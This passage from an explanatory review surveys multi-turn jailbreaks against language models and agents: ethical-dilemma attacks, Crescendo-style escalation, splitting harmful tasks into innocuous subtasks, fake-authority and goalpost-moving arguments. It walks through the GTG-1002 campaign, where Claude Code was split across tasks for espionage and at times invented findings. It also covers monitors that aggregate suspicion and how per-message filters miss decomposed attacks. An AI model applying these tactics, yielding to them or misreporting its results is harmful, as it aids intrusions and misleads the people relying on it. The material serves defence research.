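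Researchers compared TRIAL with eight other attacks, five single-turn and three multi-turn, on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. In this comparison, TRIAL used utilitarian dilemmas, which weigh one harm against a greater one.

| Target model | TRIAL | Best of the eight other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 49% |
| Vicuna-13B | 52% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 69% |
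| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 63% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 39% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 87% | 83% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14% | 37% |

TRIAL came first on four of the eight models, but only its lead on Llama-3.1-8B is clearly larger than chance would produce with 100 requests. The attacks were also allowed different numbers of turns. The table is therefore stronger evidence that dilemmas often work than that they outperform other methods. All eight models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

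On some models, the attack's success rate varied with the type of dilemma. On GPT-4o, it was 46% with utilitarian dilemmas and 61% with dilemmas about caring for dependants. Results also depended on the test set and scoring. The main attack, which used a utilitarian-style dilemma, scored 74% on GPT-4o on AdvBench, where the judge gave partial credit.

Chua and colleagues attribute the success to the model's earlier commitment, which the follow-up questions pressure it to keep. Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the attacker also gets several attempts and uses a persuasive story.

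A dilemma can be effective without any earlier commitment. In *Conflicts Make Large Reasoning Models Vulnerable to Attacks*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) added short dilemmas to harmful requests and sent each as a single message. The dilemmas claimed, for example, that the user was in danger or that harming one person would save many. On QwQ-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning, direct requests succeeded 1.5% to 23.5% of the time, depending on the test set, while requests with a dilemma succeeded 36.5% to 44% of the time. When the researchers removed the dilemma but kept the rest of the prompt's format, the success rate was 1.5% to 19%.

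The effect was smaller on the other two models. The success rate rose by 9 to 17.5 percentage points on Llama-Nemotron-8B, and from 0% to 18% on DeepSeek-R1 on a set of 50 questions. The prompts also told the models to put detailed answers in their reasoning, and a reply could count as harmful even if the final answer was a refusal, so a product that hides the reasoning might be less exposed. Dilemmas succeeded only 0.15% to 1.3% of the time on three small models with extra safety training, so reasoning about ethics doesn't inevitably create this weakness.

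The forced choice itself may not be essential either. *Moral Combat* (Khorramrouz, Wang and Levy, 2026) tests an attack that recasts a harmful request as a moral duty without offering two options. Against GPT-4.1, the attack succeeded on 66% of 50 requests at the first try and on 92% within five tries. These rates overstate GPT-4.1's own contribution, because a different model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the final answers that the judges scored, using GPT-4.1's reply and supporting historical examples.

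### What happens inside the model

Chua and colleagues examined two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to find out why dilemmas work. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. At every layer, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it to harmful requests inside dilemmas.

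The harm signal was strong in the early layers and then disappeared. On Mistral, the classifiers flagged nearly all the dilemmas up to layer 8, but detection fell sharply between layers 10 and 12 and was close to zero by layer 15. Detection stayed at about 90% for the same kinds of harmful request without a dilemma. A second method, which converts a layer's activity into the words it would favour, showed a similar pattern, with refusal words becoming likely early on and then less likely.

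Chua and colleagues conclude that the models detect the harm and that ethical reasoning then suppresses the signal. But the early signal may not represent harm. When the researchers tested similar detectors on other kinds of attack, the detectors from early layers did badly, and the researchers suggest that those detectors pick up surface patterns. A classifier that reacts to alarming words could flag a dilemma at layer 5 even if the model has not identified what the user wants.

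In successful attacks, the refusal signal returned strongly at the last layer, yet the model still produced harmful text, which is also hard to explain. Chua and colleagues suggest that the middle layers determine the model's words before the signal returns. This is doubtful, because a model of this kind selects each word only after the last layer. The signal they measured may not reliably predict whether the model will refuse.

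Liu and colleagues found a broadly compatible pattern in QwQ-32B and Llama-Nemotron-8B, where adding a dilemma changed the early layers little and the middle and late layers more. But neither set of measurements shows that the change causes compliance, and the models are far smaller than leading commercial systems, where the internal effects remain unknown.

### Refusing both options

The simplest defence is to reject the premise and name a third option. In the payday example, the shop's assistant says it can't discuss future sales and offers help with today's prices. The customer with the neighbour gets the same reply, perhaps with information about paying in instalments.

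When the choice concerns what the assistant discloses, it can always decline, so the claim that there are only two options is wrong even if the rest of the neighbour's story is true. The assistant therefore doesn't need to disprove the story. It also shouldn't say which option would be better, since the user would build on that judgement in the next message. Neither Chua and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested this kind of reply, so the case for it rests on this reasoning and not on measured success.

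The assistant must also refuse narrow questions in the same way whether the customer's guess is right or wrong, including in months when the shop has no sale planned. Otherwise, customers can infer from a refusal that a sale is coming. The drawback is that the assistant can't reassure a customer that there is no sale tomorrow, even when that is true and would help.

The safest way to do this is to decide based on the subject of the question, before checking the date. A filter that blocks only replies containing the correct date reveals that date, because the customer can ask about several dates and see which reply the filter blocks. Filters also make mistakes. An early study, *Secret-Keeping in Question Answering* (2023), found that adding one lowered accuracy on ordinary questions, and that leaks became substantially more likely as more of the questions were attempts to get the secret.

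Even if a model refuses every request for a secret in the same way, its replies to other requests can reveal the secret. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of eight commercial models that were given a secret number and told never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests. The researchers then trained a separate program to infer the number from replies to unrelated, harmless requests. The program was right every time for two-digit secrets held by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are best-case figures for the attack, since the researchers picked the most revealing of 18 kinds of request for each model. Two models leaked nothing measurable once the secret had four or more digits.

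The proposed explanation is that a model avoids the value it has to protect, and an observer can detect this. Longer secrecy instructions seemed to make the leak worse. On Claude Opus 4.6, the program identified 5% of digits under a one-line instruction, no better than chance, and 64% under a detailed policy. A shop that responds to a leak with a longer rule could therefore increase the risk. Leaving the date out of the assistant's input removes the problem and the need for most of the defences above.

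### Training a model to analyse without assisting

Developers can't easily remove dangerous knowledge from a general model. For this case, Chua and colleagues propose a training method called Ethical Reasoning Robustness (ERR), which teaches the model to give practical help with harmless requests. When helping would cause harm, the model learns to discuss the ethical question but leave out any steps that someone could use.

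ERR adds two parts to an existing model. The first is a gate, a small classifier that reads the model's activity at layer 12 and outputs a number g between 0 and 1, an estimate of how likely it is that the request seeks practical help with something harmful. The second is a set of adapters, small trainable additions to layers 16 to 31. If W₀x is a layer's normal output for an input x and A(x) is the adapter's contribution, the new output is

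y = W₀x + (g + c) A(x),

where c is a small constant. When g is high, the adapters push the model towards analysis. When g is close to zero, the model behaves almost as before. With c at zero and the gate fully closed, it would behave exactly as before, but in the experiments c was 0.01.

The gate and the adapters need separate training. Otherwise, the gate could learn to stay closed, because that avoids the penalties that come from using the adapters. Chua and colleagues therefore trained the gate first, with a penalty for opening on harmless requests, and froze it before training the adapters. The table compares their results on Llama-3.1-8B with those of circuit breakers and two other safety-training methods. RATIONAL has the model write out its safety reasoning before it replies, and RepBend pushes the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests apart. XSTest, PHTest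 and FalseReject are sets of harmless requests that sound harmful, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Version | TRIAL succeeds | XSTest refused | PHTest refused | FalseReject refused | MMLU correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66% | 7% | 3% | 42% | 61% |
| Circuit breakers | 13% | 2% | 58% | 93% | 53% |
| RATIONAL | 3% | 25% | 77% | 88% | 41% |
| RepBend | 20% | 9% | 2% | 22% | 62% |
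| ERR | 1% | 14% | 27% | 60% | 56% |
| ERR, trained on whole conversations | 0% | 4% | 3% | 19% | 51% |

Basic ERR nearly eliminated TRIAL's success but increased over-refusal on all three sets. Training on whole conversations removed that increase but somewhat reduced general knowledge. Each figure comes from only about 100 items. On Mistral, both versions of ERR cut TRIAL's success rate from 44% to 1% or less, but the share of programming problems solved fell from 66% to about 52%. RepBend cut TRIAL's success rate on Mistral to 3%, with a much smaller loss in programming.

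The near-zero success rates may overstate how well the defence works. The test requests came from StrongREJECT, which one part of the paper's appendix also lists as a source of training data. The training scenarios also came from TRIAL, so the result shows that the model resists a familiar attack but doesn't show that it would resist an attacker who has studied the defence.

Llama Guard 3, a ready-made model that checks messages for harmful content, also helped without any retraining. In a test on 50 requests, it reduced TRIAL's success rate from 76% to 16% on DeepSeek-V3 and from 56% to 36% on GPT-4o.

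The effect of ERR on ordinary ethical questions is unknown, because the three over-refusal sets are general. The gate might respond to the form of a dilemma instead of the harm in it, particularly if most of the dilemmas in its training data were harmful. For their study of the layers, Chua and colleagues wrote harmless dilemmas with the same structure as the harmful ones. Running ERR on the harmless set would show whether it still helps with a real moral question.

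### Ethics, medicine and real dilemmas

That gap matters because a model that refused every dilemma would be useless to philosophy students discussing whether one may lie to a murderer, or to doctors who have to decide who gets the last intensive-care bed. Both need an assistant that engages with the choice and sometimes takes a side.

The defences above don't require an assistant to refuse such questions. The doctor is asking for an opinion on a decision that is the doctor's to make, and giving one discloses nothing forbidden, whereas the customer with the neighbour is asking the assistant to break its own rule. A useful test is to ignore the story and consider what the user would receive. If the assistant could provide that in reply to a plain request, it can also provide it in a dilemma. If not, it can still discuss the ethics and leave that part out, for example by arguing that forging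 papers to save a refugee is right without explaining how to forge them.

The assistant should also be careful about offering a third option when someone else is making the decision. If there is only one bed for two patients, inventing an alternative would be evasive or even dangerous. But a doctor deciding whether to operate today or never needs to hear that the patient could wait for a test result.

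The objection still has some force when an honest user needs practical detail. A doctor choosing between two risky treatments may need to know the dose at which each becomes lethal, and a general discussion of risk and consent would be no use. The same information could help someone plan a poisoning. The assistant can't work out which of them is asking from the story they give, because anyone can tell it. A hospital can solve this by permitting its assistant to discuss doses and controlling who has access. On a public assistant, some honest users will get less than they need, the trade-off Glukhov and colleagues describe.

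## Gradual expansion of a permitted task

A user can get a forbidden result through gradual escalation or decomposition, without making any request that looks forbidden. Scope creep is escalation that starts from a permitted task, though attackers often combine it with decomposition.

### From planning a sale to revealing its date

An escalating customer might first ask the shop's assistant how shops plan sales, which it can answer from general knowledge. The customer then asks how many extra staff a shop of this size needs on a sale day, and then for a sample staff rota for this shop for next month. If the assistant uses the sale date in its instructions to schedule the extra staff, the rota reveals the week of the sale. That cuts the possible dates from 31 to 7, which the finer judge described earlier would score at 0.8.

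Each request seems legitimate because of the one before. Discussing staffing seems reasonable after discussing planning, and writing a rota seems reasonable after discussing staffing. The important change is from shops in general to this shop next month, but it takes only a few words and the task still looks the same.

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* set this pattern in April 2024 with its Crescendo attack. The attacker barely mentions the goal, because later messages only have to refer to the model's own replies. A filter that reads only the user's messages would find nothing to catch in "now add the dates". The attack depends on the conversation history, so a model that keeps little or none of it is more resistant, as *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) notes. A shop could hardly use that defence, since its assistant has to remember the budget to help anyone plan a month's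 shopping.

With decomposition, the customer can work out the exact day of the sale from the answers to the earlier questions about staff, prices and deliveries. Suppose the assistant says that temporary staff are working from the 12th to the 18th, current prices last until the 14th, and the shop takes no deliveries from the 10th to the 15th. The customer assumes that the sale will fall after the current prices end, on a day with temporary staff and no deliveries, which leaves only the 15th. Taken separately, the answers leave 7, 17 and 6 possible days. The questions can come in any order, so the conversation may not show an upward trend.

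### How much the earlier turns help

*Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates escalation and is named after the persuasion technique. In the classic 1966 experiment, people who had agreed to display a small sign about safe driving were much more willing to put up a large, ugly one later. In the attack, a helper model writes 12 requests that become steadily more harmful. When the target model refuses one, the attack deletes that request from the history, then either inserts a smaller step or presses the model to bring its previous answer closer to what the attacker had asked for.

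The attack succeeded on an average of 94% of JailbreakBench requests and 91% of HarmBench requests across seven models. These figures are historical, since five of the models were small open ones and the other two were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The attacker had three attempts at each goal and used about 16 queries on average.

Deleting refusals probably helps an attacker, because a model that has refused once tends to keep refusing. Deletion is easy when the application lets users edit or remove earlier turns. The developer could take away this advantage by keeping deleted turns where a monitor can read them.

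In *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) sent the same final request with and without the preceding turns to measure how much the conversation history affects whether the request succeeds. They used GPT-5 to generate 1,500 five-turn scenarios, 1,000 about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content. The conversations open with ordinary questions about a topic and end with a harmful request that includes an innocent reason for asking. The table shows how often that request succeeded on seven models.

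| Target model | Illegal activities, with history | Without | Offensive content, with history | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4% | 27.4% | 66.0% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.5% | 0.7% | 97.4% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5 | 43.9% | 28.9% | 84.6% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 24.1% | 11.6% | 68.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 14.4% | 11.8% | 80.8% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.7% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
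| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The script didn't adapt to replies or go back after a refusal, so extra tries can't explain the 32-point increases on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. This makes the study better evidence for an effect of conversation history than most attack papers, although it didn't test an equally long conversation about something else. In preliminary tests, the models refused more when the conversation mentioned the sensitive topic more often, which counts against the idea that a model simply gets used to a subject.

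The offensive-content results are harder to interpret. OpenAI's models complied with at least 71% of those requests even without any history, which left less room for an increase, and the history lowered the rate on GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini. The final message asked the model to explain an objectionable view in the first person, and people may disagree about whether a model should refuse that. The automated judge agreed with human reviewers 98% of the time, but both used the same definition of success.

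Some models had become more resistant by late 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never complied, whereas Weng and colleagues' attack had succeeded at least 84% of the time on every model they tested. The comparison is loose because their attack adapts to refusals, while Gemini was tested with a fixed script and might do worse against a persistent attacker. Newer models weren't always safer. Without conversation history, GPT-5 complied with about as many of the illegal-activity requests as GPT-4o, and with history it complied more often than the smaller models in its family.

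*Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (Nihal, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested five conversation patterns on twelve older models and found that defending a model against one pattern did not protect it against the rest. One pattern moved from general questions to specific ones and then to implementation, much as the customer who wants a rota does. It was the most effective pattern on GPT-4o mini, with a success rate of 73.6%, while DeepSeek's chat model was most vulnerable to a pattern that presented the goal as a problem to solve, at 84%. A developer who tests only the general-to-specific pattern could therefore overestimate how well a model resists scope creep.

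### Permitted actions with a forbidden result

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools, such as a calendar, a database or an email account. At each step, it writes text or calls a tool, and the tool's output becomes part of its input. Tool use makes the gradual expansion of a task riskier, because the agent may have acted before anyone reads the conversation.

Users can stretch permission for one action to cover others. Suppose the shop lets its assistant read the staff calendar so that it can tell customers when the coffee specialist is in. A customer asks about Tuesday afternoon, then about the whole week, and then asks for a copy of the month's calendar to choose a convenient day. The shop gave access for one purpose, but the tool allows all three requests.

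A series of permitted actions can also have a forbidden result. The assistant may be allowed to read the promotions folder so that it can prepare product pages, to save files in a shared workspace, and to email files to customers. If it does all three with the sale plan, a customer receives the plan. A system that checks each action against a list of allowed actions would approve every step.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured how well current agents recognise this. They built 253 harmful tasks, such as falsifying audit records or stealing data, in a simulated company with real software for databases, code, messaging and file storage. Agents received each task either whole or as a sequence of about six subtasks. A helper model wrote the subtasks so that no single instruction contained both an operation and the details that would make it harmful. The researchers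 cleared the conversation between subtasks, so only changes to files and databases linked one subtask to the next.

| Outcome | Whole task | Split into subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Six agents refused | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
| Six agents completed the task | At most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B refused | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B completed the task | 15.7% | 32.0% |

The six agents include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so this weakness isn't confined to old models. Refusing any one subtask counted as refusing the whole task. With six subtasks and independent refusals, these agents' rates would mean they refused only about 1% to 3% of subtasks.

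Splitting a task also makes it easier to carry out, so not all of the increase in completed tasks comes from evading refusals. Qwen3-Coder-30B refused fewer than a quarter of the whole tasks but completed only 15.7% of them. A small Llama model with its safety training removed completed none of the whole tasks even though it refused none, so the attacker also needs a capable agent.

When an agent failed to finish a split task, the cause was usually an error in using the software. Refusals accounted for only 2.8% to 32.1% of the failures, depending on the agent. Software-use errors offer little lasting protection, because developers are trying to eliminate them. However, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. After reading the records of the runs, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed this to overthinking.

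### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-documented real case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002 used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

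The attackers' software divided each operation into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and gave them to separate instances of Claude without revealing the wider purpose. The operators also lied to Claude, saying that they worked for genuine cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive testing.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second. People chose the targets and approved the major transitions, such as the move from exploring a network to breaking into it. In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours on a sequence that took a human operator two to ten minutes to supervise. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its results.

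The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began work on earlier detection. Anthropic is describing misuse of its own product, and its account includes no transcripts, so outsiders can't judge which requests Claude should have refused. The account does show that a real attacker found decomposition useful, and that the evidence lay more in the pattern of activity than in any one request.

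### Why a fixed threshold misses small steps

Many safety filters give each message a suspicion score and block it if the score exceeds a fixed threshold. Decomposing an attack into subtasks defeats these filters. Kothamasu and colleagues gave three such filters their subtasks one at a time, and the filters labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the subtasks harmless. Human reviewers agreed with nearly all of the labels they checked, so the filters missed the attack even though they labelled the individual subtasks correctly.

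Adding up the scores can help even when no single score is alarming. Suppose a conversation has nine messages, and the filter's scores for honest messages follow a bell curve. An attacker's messages score one standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) higher. The shop is willing to interrupt 10% of honest conversations.

If the filter judges each of the nine messages separately, it can flag only about 1.2% of honest messages without exceeding the 10% limit on false alarms per conversation. At that threshold, it catches about 62% of the attacks. If it adds up the nine scores instead, the attacker's excess grows ninefold while the random variation grows only threefold (the square root of nine), and the filter catches about 96% of the attacks at the same false alarm rate. To catch that many by judging messages separately, it would have to interrupt about 44% of honest conversations.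 The calculation assumes that the scores are independent, so the gain would be smaller in a real conversation where one odd topic raises several scores at once.

Escalation exploits a different fixed threshold, a limit on how far each request may depart from the last. If the limit is d, a user who takes n steps just below it can end up nearly n × d from the original task. Lowering the limit only makes the attacker take more steps. Comparing every request with the original task removes this problem, because the total distance must then stay below d.

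### Monitors that follow the sequence

A conversation-level monitor is a separate check that reads the whole conversation, not only the latest message. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on 582 harmful agent tasks and 583 harmless ones, each spread over several user requests. The harmful tasks had 3 to 13 requests, with a median of 7. The table shows results for four configurations that used the model Gemma 4, with false alarms on at most 10% of harmless conversations.

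| What the monitor reads and judges | Attacks flagged | First flag at a useful time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole history, judging what the tasks add up to | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole history, judging the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations that another model selected from the history | 93.2% | 49.5% |

The monitor that read the conversation history missed 4.4% of attacks, compared with 21.6% for the one that read single messages. The single-message monitor still caught far more attacks than the results from Kothamasu and colleagues would suggest. It read the agent's actions rather than the user's requests, and in many of these conversations the agent eventually did something plainly harmful.

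The last column measures whether the first alarm came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attacker's goal. A later alarm is too late to recall stolen data, and an earlier one may stop someone who has done nothing wrong. Every monitor scored poorly on this measure, almost always because it raised the alarm too early. Allowing an alarm up to four messages early raised the scores by 14 to 27 percentage points. Choosing the threshold on separate data, as a real operator must, lowered the scores by about 12 points on average.

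Early alarms aren't necessarily mistakes. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 of them and found that most came during preparation for the harmful act, and only one came when nothing harmful had appeared. An operator might welcome a warning during preparation if it leads to a closer look instead of blocking the account.

The monitors were also poor at recognising that the agent had refused. In conversations where the agent declined at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still raised an alarm 28% to 48% of the time on most models. A shop using such a monitor would interrupt many conversations that its assistant had handled correctly. These figures all come from simulated conversations that a single model wrote, and other models marked where the harm began. Two of those models chose the same message in only 67.5% of the cases they both labelled.

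An agent's task can also expand through prompt injection, where instructions are hidden in an email or web page that the agent reads. In this setting, the monitor that judged what the user's tasks added up to ranked a harmful conversation above a harmless one only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The monitor that judged the agent's latest action did so 98.5% of the time. Judging actions is clearly the better choice for an agent that reads outside material, even though its detection rate on decomposition is about one percentage point lower.

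Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that adds up moderate suspicion scores across related requests. It sums the highest scores in each group and has a language model review the group when the total is large enough. A review also requires several requests above a minimum score, so one odd message can't trigger it. Summing only the highest scores should make it harder for an attacker to hide by adding innocent requests. Pramod and colleagues cite earlier work by Chen and colleagues in which such padding made decomposition harder to recognise.

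Over two months, six people who could see the monitor's scores tried to defeat it. It caught decomposition within a single conversation in all 29 sessions, though if those sessions were independent, the true detection rate could be as low as about 90%. In Brown and colleagues' simulations, even an ordinary monitor caught nearly all such attacks, with false alarms in about 5% of sessions. On average, it caught them while the attacker was still gaining access.

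Attackers who divide the work between accounts are much harder to catch. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of those campaigns and an ordinary one caught 55%, with each raising false alarms in 1.47% of harmless conversations. Li and colleagues explain that a monitor can detect this kind of attack only if it links separate sessions.

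### Judging the result of a request

An assistant can apply a similar check before it replies. It would first restate the latest message so that it makes sense alone. For example, "Now do the same for next month" becomes "write a staff rota for this shop for next month that allows for its sales". It would then apply the earlier test for expanded tasks by asking whether it would give this new output, together with everything it has already provided, to a user who asked for it all outright.

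In the shop example, the assistant should not provide the rota, because it would reveal the week of the sale. It could still offer a rota for an imaginary shop with an invented sale date. In the decomposition example, the assistant could give the staffing dates and perhaps the last day of current prices, but by the third question it would see that the answers together identify the 15th. If the date is really secret, the assistant should stop earlier, because the first answer already narrows the sale to a week.

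Kumarappan and Mujoo propose a simpler defense called pretext stripping, in which the safety system examines the final request without the preceding conversation. If the system also kept its usual check, an attack would have to pass both, so it could succeed no more often than the lower of the two rates in their table. On GPT-4o mini, that would cut the success rate of illegal-activity requests from 33.5% to at most 0.7%. On GPT-5, up to 28.9% could still succeed, partly because the final message contains an innocent-sounding reason of its own.

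Pretext stripping works best when the request is recognisably harmful on its own and the history only disguises it. It can't detect decomposition, where a harmful task is split across several messages, because removing the history removes the other pieces. It also fails on a message such as "fill in the last column", which means nothing without the table. Restating the request in full and assessing the combined results would cover these cases, but Kumarappan and Mujoo didn't test that, and the model that restates the request could make mistakes or be misled by the user's explanations.

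One way to reduce that risk is to show the checking model what the assistant has produced but not the user's reasons for wanting it. In the table, the monitor that read only selected quotations was best at flagging a problem at a useful time. Pramod and colleagues also cite a study by Arike and colleagues in which monitors often did better when they were shown less.

### Written scope and limits on tools

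Before the conversation begins, a business can write a scope that lists the assistant's permitted tasks, the information it may use for each, and who may receive the results. For the shop, the scope might allow the assistant to use the staff calendar only to tell a customer when a named specialist is available. The system then compares each request with this text, so a series of small extensions doesn't widen what the assistant may do.

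Anything outside the scope needs new approval from the shop. Its approval of the calendar doesn't cover the promotions folder, and a manager's approval of one calendar export should end with that export.

People soon stop reading approval requests if they get too many, so the system should ask only when a task crosses a boundary. GTG-1002's operators organised their own work this way. They let the agent run without interruption except when it needed their approval to begin an intrusion, use stolen passwords or take data. These approvals would have been a useful safeguard if the owners of the targeted networks had controlled them, but the attackers did, so the approvals only gave them better control of the attack.

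Least privilege is an old rule in computer security that gives a program only the access it needs for its current task. The shop's assistant could use a tool that checks whether the coffee specialist is in on Tuesday instead of one that opens the whole calendar. An assistant that handles confidential files shouldn't also be able to email customers. If one assistant needs both abilities, the system can block outgoing messages once the assistant has opened a confidential file. This restriction applies to the sequence of actions, so it prevents a combination that separate permissions would allow.

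The main advantage of such limits over refusals and monitors is that they don't depend on the model recognising an attack. Most of Kothamasu and colleagues' tasks needed several services, with an average of 2.6, so an agent with access to only one couldn't have completed them as designed. The subtasks also relied on files from earlier subtasks. Giving each session a clean workspace would have cut off access to those files, unless the attacker could copy them across by hand. The researchers left defences to future work, so there are no detection or false-alarm rates to compare with those of the monitors. The limits would mostly inconvenience honest users whose tasks need several tools.

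Tool limits protect a business only from misuse of its own agent. The GTG-1002 attackers ran Claude through software they controlled and connected it to their own tools, so the targeted companies' permission settings did not apply to the agent. Those companies could still limit what a stolen password gave access to. The remaining defences against the agent were Claude's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring.

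## Redefining earlier rules after a refusal

After the shop's assistant declines to give the sale date, the customer can move the goalposts by asking again and arguing that the rule behind the refusal doesn't apply. The assistant then has to decide whether the rule has really changed. Comparing the request with the original task won't reveal the tactic, because the request is the same as before. Limiting the assistant's tools won't protect the date, because it is already in the assistant's instructions.

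### Four arguments against a refusal

The customer can reinterpret the rule, for example by saying that the shop wanted to keep the date from competitors, not from customers. This sounds plausible because many rules have unwritten exceptions. The shop's rule doesn't state its purpose, so the customer supplies one that exempts customers.

The customer can also claim that the rule's condition has lapsed, perhaps because the shop announced the sale this morning. This factual claim will eventually be true, but the assistant usually can't tell from the conversation whether it is true yet.

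A claim of new authority changes who appears to be speaking. The customer now says they are the shop's marketing manager and are lifting the ban, or pastes in a paragraph that looks like a message from the shop's system.

Finally, the customer can misstate what the assistant said. They might write that it promised to give them the date once they had set a budget, or that it has already named the second week and only needs to confirm the day. This could exploit a model's tendency to continue the pattern of its earlier replies, as well as sycophancy, its tendency to agree with the user. A model should reconsider a factual answer that a user disputes, because the user may be right, but it can check a claim about the conversation by rereading it, unless the application has shortened the history or the user has altered it.

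Of the strategy families in Cisco's tests, refusal reframing is the closest to goalpost-moving, and it overlaps with these arguments. Across all 15 models, the families' success rates ranged from 20.04% for Crescendo-style escalation to 29.89% for role-play, and refusal reframing fell in between.

Success depended far more on the model than on the strategy. Within each family of strategies, Conley and Chang found a gap of at least 79.51 percentage points between the most and least vulnerable models, so refusal reframing must have succeeded at least 79% of the time on one model and at most 21% on another. They tested the models without a business's system instructions, so the attackers were arguing against limits that came from training. The rates are therefore weaker evidence of how often a customer could talk a model out of a written rule like the shop's.

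### Who may change a rule

To judge any of these arguments, the assistant needs to know who set the rule, who may change it, and whether it can verify the claimed change. The shop set the rule about the sale date and only the shop may change it, and the assistant can't verify such a change from anything a customer types.

A message's authority therefore has to come from the channel it arrives through, not from its description of the sender. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) distinguishes five levels, from highest to lowest: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for an individual user, the user's messages, and data from tools. A marketing manager who writes in the customer chat has the same authority as any other user, even if they are telling the truth. If the shop wants managers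 to see the date, it can give them a staff login and record the permission in their settings.

Users may change rules they set themselves. For example, a customer who asked for replies without prices can later ask for prices. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a training set from OpenAI, uses the convention that a later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank, but not one of higher rank.

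### Ranking instructions by source

Developers train models to apply a ranking of this kind, known as an instruction hierarchy. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea by comparing a language model to an operating system. An operating system gives ordinary programs fewer privileges than it has itself, but language models treated every instruction as if it had full privileges. The paper proposed that a model should follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out that this differs from ordinary instruction-following, because a model can be good at following instructions and still obey the wrong one.

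Guo and colleagues put the model provider's system message first, followed by the developer's message, the user's message and the output of tools. The shop's instructions would count as a developer message in this scheme, which still places them above the customer's. The model starts with the set B₀ of all possible replies and works down the ranks. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that rank i accepts, then

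Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The shop's rule forbids every reply that reveals the sale date. The assistant can still give today's prices when asked, because some of the allowed replies include them. None of the allowed replies gives the sale date, and asking for it doesn't change which replies are allowed, so the assistant declines.

*IHDec* (2026), which defines the hierarchy for conversations, ranks the assistant's own earlier replies below the user's messages and above outside data. So even if the assistant really had promised the date, the promise wouldn't override the shop's rule.

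The hierarchy settles conflicts between instructions, but a customer who reinterprets the rule, or says it has lapsed, is denying that there is a conflict. If the assistant accepts that the rule covers only competitors, it will conclude that the shop would let it tell a customer the date. It can then reveal the secret while still following the hierarchy. The assistant therefore also has to apply the hierarchy when deciding what a rule means, and give a customer's account of what the shop intended no more weight than anything else the customer says.

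### How well the training works

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between a higher-ranked rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and a lower-ranked message. An attacker model wrote the message, tried it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it. A short program checked whether the reply followed the rule, and training rewarded replies that did. The trained model was also better at resisting fake system messages, a common way of claiming new authority.

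In one test, which used multi-turn conversations people had written to attack earlier OpenAI models, the score on conflicts between developer and user instructions rose from 83% to 95%. In another, 127 paid testers could refine their attacks after each failure. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the latter (an average of 52, compared with 33). Checking each reply with a second copy of the model reduced the rate to 7.1%. However, when Guo and colleagues trained an attacker model specifically against the finished version, the attacker's success rate kept climbing, so a well-resourced attacker might do better than the testers.

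Some of the high scores don't apply to the shop's problem. In one test, the model had to avoid telling a student the answer to a maths problem, and its score rose from 97% to 99%. But the test counted a reply as safe if it gave only hints, and a hint about the sale date can rule out half the month.

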